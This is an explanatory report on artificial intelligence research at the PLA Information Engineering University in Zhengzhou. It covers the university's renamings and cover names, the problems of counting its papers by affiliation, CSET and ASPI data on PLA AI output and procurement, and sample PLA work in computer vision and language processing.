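# Artificial intelligence research at the PLA Information Engineering University

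## The university and the names it publishes under

The PLA Information Engineering University (IEU) is a military university in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province in central China. It belongs to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and trains officers for the units that intercept foreign communications, attack computer networks and defend China's own. Its staff and students also publish research in fields such as cryptography, signal processing, satellite navigation and artificial intelligence. Much of this work appears in ordinary journals and conference proceedings, but it is harder to find because the university has changed its official name and many of its researchers sign their English-language papers with the name of an institute that seems to exist in name only.

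### History and parent forces

The PLA formed the university in 1999 by merging several military institutes, including the PLA Information Engineering Institute, which gave the new university its name, and the PLA Institute of Surveying and Mapping. The university is known for cyber operations, but it also publishes papers on satellite navigation and the movement of the earth's crust because it absorbed the surveying institute.

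The university was originally under the General Staff Department, which was the PLA's central headquarters at the time and whose Third Department ran signals intelligence (the interception and analysis of other countries' communications). In *Picking flowers, making honey*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), Joske (2018) describes the university as an important actor in the PLA's cyber operations and one of the main places where its signals intelligence officers train. Training is the best-documented part of the university's work for the PLA's cyber and signals intelligence units, and much less is publicly known about the rest.

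At the end of 2015 the PLA created the Strategic Support Force, which brought space, cyber and electronic warfare under one command. The university joined the new force and was renamed the Strategic Support Force Information Engineering University. It was close to the force's operational side. According to Red Sky Alliance's *Update on China's Military Cyber Force Headquarters*, a former head of the university, Zheng Junjie, went on to command the force's cyber branch, the Network Systems Department.

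The Strategic Support Force lasted a little over eight years. On 19 April 2024, the PLA dissolved it and divided its parts among three new forces directly under the Central Military Commission, the highest body in the Chinese armed forces (Costello, *The Cyberspace Force*, 2025). One of these, the Cyberspace Force, inherited the units that matter most to the university in Zhengzhou. Costello describes five regional bases that absorbed the PLA's old signals intelligence bureaus, and a sixth that handles cyber attack, electronic warfare and psychological warfare.

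The best recent source on the university's place in this arrangement is Weiss and Green's *The PLA Goes Back to School* (2025), an article for the security firm Margin Research. They report that the university "still maintains its old name and location", and that most of the PLA's cyber officers will train there and then join the Cyberspace Force, although a reorganisation in May 2025 moved some of its teaching elsewhere.

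It is unclear which name "old name" refers to. The Chinese name that Weiss and Green print includes the Strategic Support Force, and it would be odd for the university to keep a force that no longer exists in its name. They also use the abbreviation CSFEU once without explaining it, apparently for a Cyberspace Force university. A March 2026 copy of the Wikipedia article *PLA Information Engineering University* gives a Chinese name that mentions no force (中国人民解放军信息工程大学), and a companion article, *People's Liberation Army Cyberspace Force*, places the university under that force. Wikipedia is weak evidence for an official title, and no official Chinese page from 2025 or 2026 has been found to confirm the name. The university is probably called simply the PLA Information Engineering University again, with the Cyberspace Force as its parent.

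### The cover names

Anyone counting the university's papers can deal with an official renaming by adding the extra name to the search. Cover names are a bigger problem. These are civilian-sounding institute names that researchers use in place of a military affiliation. The main source on them is Joske's study of the PLA's work with foreign universities in general. Joske identified two dozen new cases of PLA scientists who had travelled abroad while obscuring their military affiliation, at least 17 of them to Australia.

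Two of the cover names are linked to Zhengzhou. The more common is the Zhengzhou Information Science and Technology Institute. On 3 October 2018 Joske searched Scopus, a large database of peer-reviewed literature, for three spellings of this name and found 1,317 papers. Joske also checked where a sample of the authors worked and could show that nearly all of them were at the university. The study doesn't give the sample's size or explain how Joske chose it, so readers can't calculate an error rate from "nearly all".

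The university's name can differ between the Chinese and English parts of the same paper. In 2010 Zhang Xiyong, Guo Hua and Teng Jihong published an article on constructing "quasi-bent functions" in *Gongcheng Shuxue Xuebao*, a Chinese journal of engineering mathematics. Bent functions turn a string of bits into a single bit and are as far from linear as possible, which matters to cipher designers because linear functions are easy to attack. The article is in Chinese, with the abstract and author details also given in English. The first author's affiliation is the PLA Information Engineering University in the Chinese text but the Zhengzhou Information Science and Technology Institute in the English version.

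Searching English-language records for the university's official name doesn't turn up this paper, because its English affiliation contains neither "PLA" nor "university". Searching Chinese-language records for the Chinese name would find it. An analyst who works only in English could therefore wrongly conclude that the paper isn't the university's.

The other name, the Zhengzhou Institute of Surveying and Mapping, belonged to a real institute until the merger of 1999. On 27 August 2018, Joske searched Scopus for two spellings of the name and found 285 papers published since 2000. One contributor is Zhu Xinhui, a lecturer in navigation technology who submitted a doctoral thesis to the university in 2012 and visited the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in 2015 and 2016. Zhu's affiliation on a 2016 article in the journal *Sensors*, about measuring vertical movements of the earth's crust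 by laser, is the surveying institute, which had ceased to exist 17 years earlier.

Joske treats the older name as cover, but it may also be habit. People go on using an institution's old name after a merger, and a mapping specialist in Zhengzhou might do the same. The best evidence comes from a symposium on mobile mapping that UNSW hosted in December 2015. Nine presenters gave the surveying institute as their affiliation, while others in the same programme openly gave the university. The real name was therefore available to anyone who wanted to use it, but a strict policy of concealment would hardly have let colleagues print it there. Joske leaves open whether each researcher chooses or whether the choice depends on how sensitive the work is. The reason doesn't affect a count of the university's papers, because the researchers worked there in either case.

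The two totals, 1,317 and 285, cover every subject, and nobody has published a breakdown showing how many of the papers concern artificial intelligence. They also exclude everything the university's researchers published under its own name. Joske compared open and covert papers for the Rocket Force Engineering University in Xi'an, where English-language papers under the cover name outnumbered the open ones between 2000 and 2015. The study has no such comparison for the university in Zhengzhou.

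### Foreign co-authors

Joske's headline figures on foreign collaboration cover the PLA as a whole. To get them, Joske searched Scopus for 16 names of PLA institutions and their aliases, excluded medical institutions, and counted the papers with at least one overseas co-author. The yearly number rose from about a hundred in 2006 to more than seven hundred by 2017. The university's official name and both of its cover names were among the 16 search terms, but Joske reports no separate result for any of them.

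The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), the PLA's largest science and technology university, accounted for about 80 per cent of the papers that PLA scientists wrote with overseas colleagues. All the other institutions on the list together accounted for the remaining fifth or so, so the Information Engineering University's share is unknown but can be no higher than roughly that.

The same caution applies to the study's best-known number, its estimate that the PLA has sent more than 2,500 military scientists abroad since 2007. Joske started from a Chinese newspaper's statement that NUDT had sent 1,600 people, assumed that this covered 2007 to 2013, and got about 230 a year. At that rate, NUDT would have sent well over 2,000 people by 2018. Joske then divided by NUDT's 80 per cent share of joint papers to estimate the total for the whole PLA. A second set of data, which Joske kept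 private so that nobody would remove it from the internet, supported the result. The calculation assumes that NUDT's share of the people sent abroad matches its share of joint papers, and it uses no data from Zhengzhou.

The study names a handful of cases from Zhengzhou. Besides Zhu Xinhui, it identifies Guo Jianfeng, an associate professor who works on navigation data and spent a year at Curtin University in Perth in 2014. Curtin's website described Guo as on leave from the "Institute of Surveying and Mapping, Zhengzhou". Zhu Yijun, an associate professor of signals engineering, went to McMaster University in Canada in 2011 under the name of the Information Science and Technology Institute. Seven more researchers with that affiliation appear in the programme of a 2014 signal processing conference on Australia's Gold Coast, which experts from American, Australian and Korean defence research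 agencies also attended. These cases prove that the practice existed but can't show how common it was.

The study includes no reply from the university. CNN's *Chinese army scientists exploiting Western universities, report says* (2018) mentions a request for comment to the Chinese Foreign Ministry, but no answer is known. Two of the host universities had already defended their links with the PLA against earlier criticism. UNSW's deputy vice-chancellor wrote in 2017 that fears for the university's intellectual property or security were "entirely unfounded". Curtin insisted that its scientists' work with PLA experts on explosions and projectiles was civilian research and broke no law. As Joske reports them, neither response addresses the visitors from Zhengzhou or the names they used. Joske said in an interview for Times Higher Education's *Western universities urged to rethink Chinese military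 ties* that many universities seemed not to know their researchers were working with the PLA at all.

### Which papers count as the university's

Studies that count an institution's papers nearly always go by affiliation, the institution that an author names on the paper. ASPI used this method, as did the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, when it counted papers by China's security forces. The analyst draws up a list of names and spellings, searches a database for them, removes duplicates and counts what is left. The result depends almost entirely on the list. If it is too short, the count misses papers like the one on quasi-bent functions. A careless list can also add papers from other institutions, because the short Chinese form of the university's name, 信息工程大学, is part of the Chinese names of two civilian universities, one in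 Nanjing and one in Chengdu.

A workable rule is to count a paper as the university's if at least one author, in any language version of the paper, lists an official name of the university or a name that independent evidence ties to it. Papers from the Zhengzhou Information Science and Technology Institute count because Joske's sample ties that name to the university, although a few of their authors may have worked elsewhere. Papers from the Zhengzhou Institute of Surveying and Mapping count only from 2000 onwards, because it was a separate institution before the merger.

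Papers written jointly with a civilian university also count, either in full or as a fraction. In 2012 Zhu Yijun published an article on wireless receivers with Jiankang Zhang of McMaster and a third author, Hongyi Yu. Full counting credits one paper to the university in Zhengzhou and one to McMaster. Fractional counting divides the paper by author, so if Yu also signed from Zhengzhou, the university there would get two thirds of a paper and McMaster one third. Full counting is better for showing which research the university took part in, but the totals of different institutions no longer add up to the number of papers, which matters when comparing their shares.

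Papers by people who move between institutions are harder to classify. The simplest policy is to go by the affiliation on the paper, regardless of where the author works now. A graduate's thesis work then counts as the university's, even if the graduate later publishes for a company, whose papers are counted separately. This policy misses some papers that arguably ought to count, such as those that an officer on a year's visit abroad signs with only the host's name. An analyst could try to recover them by following individuals from job to job, but many Chinese names look identical in Latin letters. Joske withheld the details of the university's visitors to the United States for fear of confusing them with other people. Missing a few papers seems a smaller mistake than attributing a military affiliation to the wrong person.

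In the remaining papers, authors name only a laboratory as their affiliation. Joske's 16 search terms include the National Digital Switching System Engineering and Technological Research Center separately from the university and its cover names, and the study doesn't explain how the centre relates to any of them. A paper from such a centre can count toward the university's total only if another document, such as an admissions guide or a staff page, shows that the centre is part of the university. An address in Zhengzhou is not enough, because the city also has civilian universities.

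## Laboratories and AI teaching

Judging by their names, the laboratories that open sources tie to the university appear to work on computing and telecommunications, fields in which researchers often use AI as a tool. None is named as an AI laboratory. The university trains cyber officers, but it is unconfirmed whether it offers a degree in AI, or even a single course.

### The laboratories

The most useful source on the laboratories is ASPI's *China Defence Universities Tracker*, a database of Chinese institutions that do military or security research. Its entry for the university lists 18 subordinate units, from a political department to a training base. They include the State Key Laboratory of Mathematical Engineering and Advanced Computing and the National Digital Switching System Engineering and Technological Research Center, which both appear as author affiliations on papers. ASPI also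 lists both names as aliases for the university, alongside the cover names, so anyone who uses the database to check an affiliation will attribute a paper from either laboratory to the university.

That goes further than Joske's study, which searched for the switching centre without explaining whose it was. But ASPI published both works, so they aren't independent confirmation. The database alone makes the link probable, but a staff page, or a paper that gives the laboratory and the university in a single address, would be better evidence.

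It is harder to tell whether either laboratory belongs to the university alone. ASPI marks some laboratories elsewhere as shared, such as two at Nanchang Hangkong University that the state aircraft manufacturer AVIC helps to run. The entry for Zhengzhou has no such note, which is weak evidence that the university has no partner in either laboratory. But partners can be hard to identify. ASPI suspects, based on job advertisements, that China's nuclear weapons complex helps to manage a laboratory for superhard materials at Jilin University. If either Zhengzhou laboratory has an unlisted partner, some authors who list only that laboratory as their affiliation may work for the partner.

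ASPI doesn't say what the two laboratories were set up to do, so their names are the main guide. "Mathematical engineering and advanced computing" suggests heavy calculation and the powerful computers it requires. Codebreakers and people who train large AI models need both. A digital switching system routes telephone calls and other traffic through a network, so the second laboratory presumably began in telecommunications. Its researchers might use machine learning (software that finds patterns in examples instead of following hand-written rules) to sort network traffic, though this is a guess.

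ASPI says the university is responsible for building the Henan Provincial Laboratory of Visible Light Communication. Visible light communication sends data by making lamps flicker faster than the eye can see. Two more provincial laboratories in Henan, one for image processing and one for cyberspace, may also be connected with the university, but ASPI lists neither and their status is unconfirmed. The image-processing laboratory is more relevant to AI because most modern image recognition relies on machine learning. If it belongs to the university, it may be the closest thing there to an AI laboratory.

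### AI as a subject and AI as a tool

The term "AI laboratory" is useful if it means a laboratory that studies AI. One that studies networks or codes and uses machine learning as a tool is still a cyber or computing laboratory. *China's CyberAI Talent Pipeline* (Cary, 2021), a CSET policy brief, describes both kinds of research at the University of Science and Technology of China, a civilian university. One professor there was studying attacks on deep learning systems (the many-layered neural networks behind most current AI) and defences against them. Two others were applying machine learning to network security. A keyword search would group all three together, although only the first was studying AI itself.

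By this test, and judging only by their names, the two laboratories in Zhengzhou are a computing laboratory and a telecommunications laboratory that may use AI. One of them may have a group devoted to AI, but only that laboratory's papers could show this.

ASPI's database lists no AI institute among the university's subsidiaries. It would probably include a public one if it existed, since it lists the university's blockchain research institute in Shenzhen. The research topics that ASPI assigns to the university include cryptography, cyber, computer science and surveying, but not AI. The database does use AI as a topic for other institutions, such as the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, which has an AI research centre.

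But the missing topic label is weak evidence. ASPI describes Nanjing Normal University as strong in AI but assigns it only one topic, surveying and mapping. The entry for the Information Engineering University is also out of date, as it still places the university under the Strategic Support Force. According to ASPI's *The 2025 expansion* (2025), the enlarged database covers many new research centres for dual-use technologies (those with both civilian and military uses). A newer entry may include laboratories that the older one lacks.

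### Degrees and courses

The university's academies are roughly equivalent to a civilian university's faculties. ASPI lists academies for command information systems, electronic technology, encryption, foreign languages, geospatial information, cyberspace security, navigation and basic officer education. Network Engineering, one of the tracks for future commanders, trains technical officers for cyber attack and defence. Machine learning would be useful in nearly all of these subjects, but the names alone don't show whether it is taught in any of them.

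It is unconfirmed whether the university has a named degree in AI or data science. The best evidence would be its admissions list, which names the degrees open to new applicants, but no copy for 2025 or 2026 has been found.

If the list can be found, the Chinese version would be clearer than a translation, because English uses "intelligence" for both 智能 (as in artificial intelligence) and 情报 (the information spies collect). At a university that trains intelligence officers, a degree translated as "intelligence studies" could easily have nothing to do with AI.

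A named AI degree would also be stronger evidence of AI teaching than a course, because it requires several years of teaching material and enough specialists to teach it. A cybersecurity degree can include AI by adding one optional class, and CSET's study used that lower standard.

### What CSET found, and what it couldn't see

In 2017 China's Ministry of Education and its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, began certifying some universities as World-Class Cybersecurity Schools. The PLA Information Engineering University in Zhengzhou was one of the first seven, and four more followed in 2019. Cary reports that researchers at the university praised the scheme for standardising teaching materials, emphasising staff with practical experience, and encouraging internships and competitions.

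Cary found that eight of the 11 schools included at least one class on AI or machine learning in their cybersecurity degrees. Cary also looked at 20 American degree programmes that hold a US government certification in cyber operations. Only one, at Northeastern University, had such a class, and it was optional.

The table lists the university in Zhengzhou as "Inaccessible", which means the answer is unknown rather than "no". The university's website was largely closed to outside readers, and Cary could find nothing about its courses or its professors' research. Wuhan University's course list was also closed, but individual professors' web pages mentioned classes on AI and security, so Wuhan counted as a "yes".

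The PLA Information Engineering University probably taught machine learning, judging by the other schools in the group. Cary could not access information on it or on Huazhong University of Science and Technology. Of the other nine schools, eight had a machine-learning class. The main table marks the ninth, Shandong University, as a "no", but the appendix lists a machine-learning class there for undergraduates and graduate students. If the appendix is right, all nine taught the subject.

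But this inference is weaker than it looks. The certificate isn't proof, because China doesn't publish the criteria, and Cary infers from the differences between schools that AI classes are optional. The nine visible schools are also not a fair sample, because they are all civilian and Zhengzhou is the only military university of the 11. A military university prepares its students for particular posts, so it may choose its courses differently, and it has more reason to keep them off the internet.

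Even a "yes" in the table would show little, because the schools that received one differ so much. Beihang University in Beijing and the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications (BUPT) both received a "yes". At Beihang, doctoral students in cybersecurity had one class on AI and its security applications, and undergraduates apparently had none. At BUPT, three of the ten research areas open to graduate students in cybersecurity combined the subject with AI or machine learning.

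A "no" can be just as misleading. Carnegie Mellon University has one of the strongest AI departments in the world, but it gets a "no" because Cary examined only its master's degree in information security with a specialisation in cyber operations. The table shows what one degree contained around 2021 and can't measure how much AI a university teaches or studies as a whole.

The study is also more than five years old. AI has spread widely through cybersecurity since then, so a leading school for cyber officers probably now teaches some of it. This inference is based only on general trends, without evidence from Zhengzhou.

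The PLA also does not depend on its university in Zhengzhou for people who know both subjects. According to Cary, two of the civilian schools, the University of Science and Technology of China and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, signed an agreement with the Strategic Support Force in 2017 to help supply the force with talent. Both schools are marked "yes" in the table. The PLA could therefore have recruited graduates with AI training even if its own university offered none.

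### The 2025 reorganisation

Weiss and Green describe how the PLA divided up its cyber teaching in May 2025, a year after the university's parent force was dissolved. Foreign-language training moved from the university to NUDT. Battlefield information assurance, which means keeping military data and communications secure and working in the field, went to the new Information Support Force Engineering University in Wuhan. The university in Zhengzhou kept cryptography, network security and heavily mathematical research, and stayed about the same size.

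The PLA assembled the new university from parts of NUDT and the Army Engineering University. Its main campus in Wuhan used to be NUDT's college of information and communications, and a smaller campus in Chongqing was a school for non-commissioned officers in communications. The new university claims to have seven national military laboratories, but Weiss and Green couldn't verify where they are. The laboratories more likely came from the two parent universities than from Zhengzhou.

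Weiss and Green don't list AI among the subjects of any of the three universities, but they include the use of new technologies such as AI among the tasks of the Cyberspace Force, which most of Zhengzhou's cyber graduates will join. The force therefore has a reason to want officers who understand AI, but it is unknown whether the university has changed its courses accordingly. Weiss and Green say there is little public information on the new curricula or on which staff went where.

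They got round this partly by mapping the campuses with online maps, satellite images and videos from Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The method works well for large landmarks such as libraries and running tracks, but less well for AI, because a machine-learning class can meet in any room with computers.

The loss of foreign languages is the change most likely to affect the university's AI research. In June 2017 the university absorbed the PLA Foreign Languages University in Luoyang, another city in Henan. ASPI describes the enlarged university as one of the most important language schools for Chinese military intelligence officers. For almost eight years, linguists and computer scientists belonged to the same institution. Having both is useful for machine translation, speech recognition and software that searches large amounts of foreign text, because somebody has to supply good examples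 in each language and judge whether the results are right.

Neither Weiss and Green nor ASPI discusses language-related AI research at the university, so what follows is inference. If the linguists moved with the teaching, some of this research has probably moved to NUDT, which would then have both the language specialists and its own large engineering staff. Researchers in Zhengzhou could continue work that depends more on computing than on knowing a language, such as making models run faster or detecting machine-written text. They could also keep working with the linguists remotely. But Weiss and Green mention only the transfer of training, and researchers don't always move when a teaching programme does.

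The transfer could also distort counts of papers by affiliation. If a translation researcher in Luoyang signed as a member of the university in 2024 and of NUDT in 2026, the university's count would fall and NUDT's would rise, even though the same person was doing the same work. The shift would take time to appear, because journals often publish papers many months after submission. A fall in the university's language-related AI papers after 2025 would therefore be poor evidence that the PLA had lost interest in the subject.

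## How much AI research it publishes, and its rank within the PLA

None of the sources consulted gives a total for the university's AI papers or patents, or ranks it against other PLA institutions. The published counts group it with other institutions, so they give only an upper limit on its share of the PLA's AI papers, and that limit is too high to be very informative.

### How CSET counted AI papers

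The most detailed count is by Murdick, Chou and colleagues (2021), in *The Public AI Research Portfolio of China's Security Forces*, a data brief for CSET. It covers the PLA, the Ministry of Public Security (the national police) and the People's Armed Police (a paramilitary force) from 2010 to 2019.

The team collected papers from China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the largest database of Chinese-language scholarship, and from three worldwide, largely English-language databases. They counted a paper as the PLA's if at least one author listed a PLA affiliation. They identified the AI papers using software trained to recognise AI research and a list of Chinese keywords.

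They then sorted the papers by topic. CSET had already divided more than 100 million papers worldwide into about 127,000 research clusters, which are groups of papers that cite one another more than they cite papers outside the group. A cluster usually corresponds to a research problem, such as tracking a moving object on video. Murdick and colleagues treated a cluster as AI-relevant if at least 25 per cent of its papers were about AI. Their detailed results leave out AI papers in clusters below that threshold.

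The team began the topic analysis with 49,105 Chinese-language AI papers, but only 13,093 of them were in AI-relevant clusters. The security forces' AI output therefore looks nearly four times as large under the broad definition as under the narrow one.

The narrow definition probably lowers the university's count of AI papers. Much of its known research is in subjects such as cryptography and navigation, and a paper that applies machine learning to satellite signals may mostly cite other work on satellite signals. CSET's method would then put the paper in a navigation cluster, where AI papers could easily make up less than 25 per cent of the total.

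Murdick and colleagues found 51,602 AI papers available only in CNKI, or 93 per cent of the total. The other 3,734 appeared mostly in English-language venues. Across all subjects, the Chinese-language share was lower, at 83 per cent. A search of only the worldwide databases will miss most of the PLA's AI papers.

The forces' AI output also rose by about 18 per cent a year, or 1,116 papers, from 2017 to 2019, while their total output fell by about 3 per cent a year. Some of that fall may come from the databases themselves, in which the number of papers worldwide also fell by just under 2 per cent a year. None of the sources consulted has a PLA-wide count of AI papers for any year after 2020.

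### An upper limit on the university's share

The brief gives no figure for the university. In the detailed results, Murdick and colleagues divide the PLA into the air force, the navy, the rocket force and a mixed group labelled "Ground Force/Miscellaneous". This group includes the army, NUDT, the Academy of Military Sciences (the PLA's main research institute), the department that develops equipment, and the Strategic Support Force, then the university's parent. It probably also includes the university's papers, although the brief doesn't name the university.

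The table shows how many of the Chinese-language papers in AI-relevant clusters came from the mixed group.

| Type of research | Mixed group | All security forces | Mixed group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI and machine learning | 3,190 | 6,661 | 48% |
| Computer vision | 2,963 | 5,503 | 54% |
| Natural language processing | 283 | 383 | 74% |
| Robotics | 304 | 546 | 56% |

If the university's papers are all in the mixed group, its share can't exceed the group's, which is 54 per cent of the counted papers on computer vision (software that interprets images) and 74 per cent of those on natural language processing (software that works with human language).

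These are upper limits, which the university would reach only if it contributed to every paper from the group. If it wrote a tenth of the group's computer vision papers, its share of the total would be about 5 per cent, and if it wrote half, about 27 per cent. Nothing in the brief favours either number.

The 74 per cent share for language processing rests on only 283 papers in ten years, and NUDT or the Academy of Military Sciences could have written most of them, so it may not reflect the work of the linguists who joined the university in 2017. The table also leaves out papers published outside CNKI, which matter more in this field than in the others. The security forces published in 186 language-processing clusters, and the team counted 89 of these only after adding papers from outside CNKI.

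Even the ceilings are approximate. The totals are sums of the figures for each force, so a paper by authors from two forces may count twice. Papers that researchers signed with a cover name may be missing from the count. The Strategic Support Force didn't exist for the first six years of the period, so the university's earlier papers could have entered the mixed group only through some other search term.

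Murdick and colleagues also examine one or two clusters from each force in more detail. For the mixed group, they chose a cluster about robots that cross rough ground. NUDT wrote 10 of the 18 papers in that cluster, and the brief doesn't mention the Information Engineering University among the other contributors.

### CSET's count of PLA universities

A later supplement by CSET comes closer, because it covers 37 universities run by the PLA and lists the Information Engineering University by name. It is undated but cites an article from April 2022, and its data run from 2010 to 2020. It uses a broad definition of AI research, counting any paper with at least one keyword from CSET's list in its title, abstract or full text. In 2020, 19 per cent of the PLA universities' papers met this definition, compared with 16 per cent for the Seven Sons of National Defence, seven universities under the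 industry ministry that work closely with the PLA. The Seven Sons published more AI papers in total.

The supplement reports only a combined result for the 37 institutions, an average of 19 per cent. Because they include medical universities, flight schools and schools for non-commissioned officers as well as NUDT, the average is a poor guide to any one of them.

The 19 per cent can't be used to estimate how many of the 1,317 papers that Joske found under the university's more common cover name were about AI. Joske's total covers every year up to 2018 in a database of mostly English-language research, whereas the 19 per cent is for 2020 alone and mostly reflects papers in Chinese.

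This university's papers are hard to count, as CSET's search terms show. The printed list includes the university's official names and those of institutes it absorbed, including the language university in Luoyang, but neither of its cover names. CSET left some variants off the printed list, so the search may have included the cover names. The printed Chinese terms for the university itself also require a military prefix, such as 解放军 ("Liberation Army"). This excludes civilian universities in Nanjing and Chengdu with similar names, but it would also miss authors who gave their affiliation only as 信息工程大学 ("Information Engineering University").

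The supplement has a separate count for the Strategic Support Force and the Equipment Development Department, two bodies that analysts consider key drivers of AI in the PLA. CSET describes their output as low and found none of their AI papers outside CNKI. But the university's official Chinese name in those years contained 战略支援部队, the term CSET used to search for the force. The force's count may therefore include some of the university's AI papers, and the same papers may appear in both counts.

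This overlap could explain part of a spike in the two bodies' AI papers after 2017, which CSET notes coincided with China's national AI plan of that year. But once the university took the force's name, papers that its researchers would have written anyway began to match the search. If so, it is surprising that CSET found nothing outside CNKI, unless the researchers signed their English-language work with other names.

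### Comparison with other PLA institutions

ASPI's older database describes the university as one of the PLA's five comprehensive universities, along with NUDT and the engineering universities of the army, navy and air force. Those four and the Academy of Military Sciences are the natural comparison, but none of the sources consulted gives separate AI paper counts for these institutions using the same method and years.

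NUDT probably publishes the most AI research in the PLA, judging by its size and its dominance of the PLA's papers with foreign co-authors. But those papers cover all subjects, and foreign co-authorship is a poor guide to how much a university publishes in Chinese.

The order of the others is unknown. The four types of research in the 2021 brief add up to 1,926 papers for the air force and 1,899 for the navy. These totals cover every unit in each service, so they too are only upper limits on the engineering universities' output.

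A fair comparison would have to include papers in CNKI and apply one definition of AI throughout. It would also have to count papers published under each institution's cover names, because institutions outside Zhengzhou have used them too. Counting those papers for only one university would inflate its rank.

The ranking also depends on the years it covers, because the May 2025 reorganisation that Weiss and Green describe changed NUDT and the Army Engineering University as well as the university in Zhengzhou. A ranking that ends in 2024 would compare only the old institutions, while one that runs through 2026 would mix old and new.

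Murdick and colleagues don't count patents by institution, though they mention individual ones, such as a 2015 patent from the People's Armed Police on detecting messages hidden in images.

### Rank by citations

A university can publish many papers that few people cite. If one institution publishes 1,000 AI papers, including 20 of the most cited in the field, and another publishes 200, including 40 of the most cited, the first ranks higher by total papers and the second by highly cited papers.

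ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker, which is separate from its database of universities, ranks countries and institutions in each of 74 technologies by their share of the most-cited 10 per cent of papers from a five-year period. The Strategist's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker* (2025), an article on ASPI's commentary site, reports that computer vision and generative AI were among ten technologies added that year. In the next update, covering 2021 to 2025, China led in 69 of the 74 technologies, according to The Strategist's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker*. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a civilian body, came first in 30. Neither article names a PLA university.

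In September 2025 ASPI added these rankings to the profiles of more than 40 institutions in its universities database. It is unconfirmed whether the Information Engineering University was one of them. Most of the database is behind a paywall, and ASPI's *Help & Support* page lists only three free profiles, all of civilian-run universities. ASPI also says there that later updates will add new material on military institutions, so many of them probably had no ranking at first. ASPI's release notes up to November 2026 list changes to the entries for NUDT and the Army Engineering University but don't mention the Information Engineering University.

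A ranking by citations would probably understate the university's output, because most PLA research on AI is in Chinese and researchers abroad are less likely to read and cite it. Work published under a cover name might also not be credited to the university.

ASPI bases the database's risk ratings on how close an institution is to China's military and security services, so a high rating for a military university is not evidence that it is good at AI.

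### What the PLA buys

Papers and citations do not show which AI systems the PLA uses, and purchasing records are better evidence of that. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, studied 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They identified the notices with keywords and a language model, and a person decided the cases where the two disagreed. Their definition of AI includes drones, specialised chips and data labelling as well as software.

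Universities that publish the most AI papers don't necessarily win the most contracts. Tsinghua University in Beijing produced more than 1,600 AI papers in CNKI in 2020 but won only seven of these contracts in two years. Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the Seven Sons and a specialist in drones, won 33. A contract also pays for a particular product or piece of work, while a paper may never lead to either.

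McFaul and colleagues don't name the Information Engineering University in their discussion of the suppliers, and their figures show that it wasn't among the 15 that won the most contracts. The 11 state-owned companies and defence-linked research institutions they count in the top 15 are seven companies, three of the Seven Sons and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so none is a PLA university.

Probably at most one PLA university appears further down the list. Fifty-one universities won two or more contracts, and ASPI rates 29 of them as high or very high risk, a group that would almost certainly include any PLA university. ASPI classes 21 of the 29 as civilian, and another seven are the Seven Sons. The last could be a PLA university, but its identity is unconfirmed. The PLA Information Engineering University could also have won a single contract, which this count would miss because McFaul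 and colleagues looked closely only at organisations with at least two.

The PLA could be using the university's research even if the university appears in few of these notices. The PLA is the buyer in most of them, and the university, as part of the PLA, can presumably give software to its parent force without bidding for a public contract. The data also leaves out secret contracts.

The university is more likely to appear as a customer. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in the same two years. Any requests from the university would show what AI systems it wanted, and perhaps what it couldn't build itself, but it is unconfirmed whether the study includes any.

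The PLA also gets much of its AI from civilian companies. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes requests for DJI drones, Unitree robot dogs and iFlytek algorithms, and reports that the PLA is adopting commercially available large language models. If the PLA can buy a good model, it may need its universities less for building AI than for training people to use it. Such training may be the university's most important role, but counts of papers and contracts don't measure it. PLA experts quoted by ASPI called the university the only military academy for the forces that carry out cyber and electronic warfare.

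## What the papers and patents study

The university almost certainly publishes some AI research, since CSET classed about a fifth of PLA universities' papers as AI-related in 2020. But none of the sources consulted describes an AI paper or patent that names the university. Most of them cover the PLA as a whole, so the lack of examples isn't evidence that such work doesn't exist. The way to find it would be to search CNKI and a patent database for the university's names.

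The sources show what other PLA researchers work on in computer vision, natural language processing, knowledge graphs, data mining and intelligence analysis, five fields that suit the university. Most of the examples below come from NUDT, the Academy of Military Sciences and Li Bicheng, a specialist in AI and online opinion. *Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2024) reports that Li spent an entire career at PLA research institutions before becoming a professor at Huaqiao University, which is civilian. Huaqiao lists seven of Li's papers from 2015 to 2017. Whether Li wrote any of them in Zhengzhou is unconfirmed, and the selection is only illustrative.

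### Computer vision

The usual tasks with satellite and aerial photographs are labelling each patch of ground as forest, road or water, finding objects such as ships, and comparing two images of the same place to see what has changed. Programs trained on ordinary photographs do badly at these tasks because a ship seen from above may cover only a few pixels and point in any direction. The university's surveyors make maps from such images, which gives it a reason to study the subject.

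*Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a report for the security firm Recorded Future, describes a patent application that NUDT filed in October 2024 for software to combine satellite imagery with a large language model. When a user asks about a target in ordinary language, the software determines that the request needs satellite survey data and images, prepares the data and analyses the target area. The patent application refers repeatedly to two models from the American company Meta, Llama 2 and Code Llama. The language model chooses and orders the steps, so the results still depend on the quality of the image analysis.

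One of Li's papers, from 2017, is about searching a collection of images. Its title names two techniques, a "visual dictionary" and "query expansion". To build a visual dictionary, a program usually cuts many images into small patches and groups those that look alike. Each group serves as a "word", and the program finds similar images by comparing how often each word occurs in them. In query expansion, the program adds words from the best matches to the original query and searches again. This can find a building photographed from a different angle, but if the first matches are wrong, the second search will be worse.

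### Natural language processing

Natural language processing includes translating text, summarising it and identifying the people, places and events it mentions. The best-documented PLA work on large language models comes from the Academy of Military Sciences. In June 2024 its researchers and colleagues from two civilian universities published a study in which they adapted a version of Llama for open-source intelligence, which is drawn from publicly available material. They claimed that the model could support intelligence analysis, planning and command decisions, but wrote that current language models produce made-up facts too often for direct use in this work.

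The academy's information research centre applied in December 2024 to patent a model that writes short news briefs in Chinese from English-language websites. The method is fine-tuning, which means training a general model further on examples of the task. The applicants argued that general models lack the understanding and judgement that military open-source intelligence work needs.

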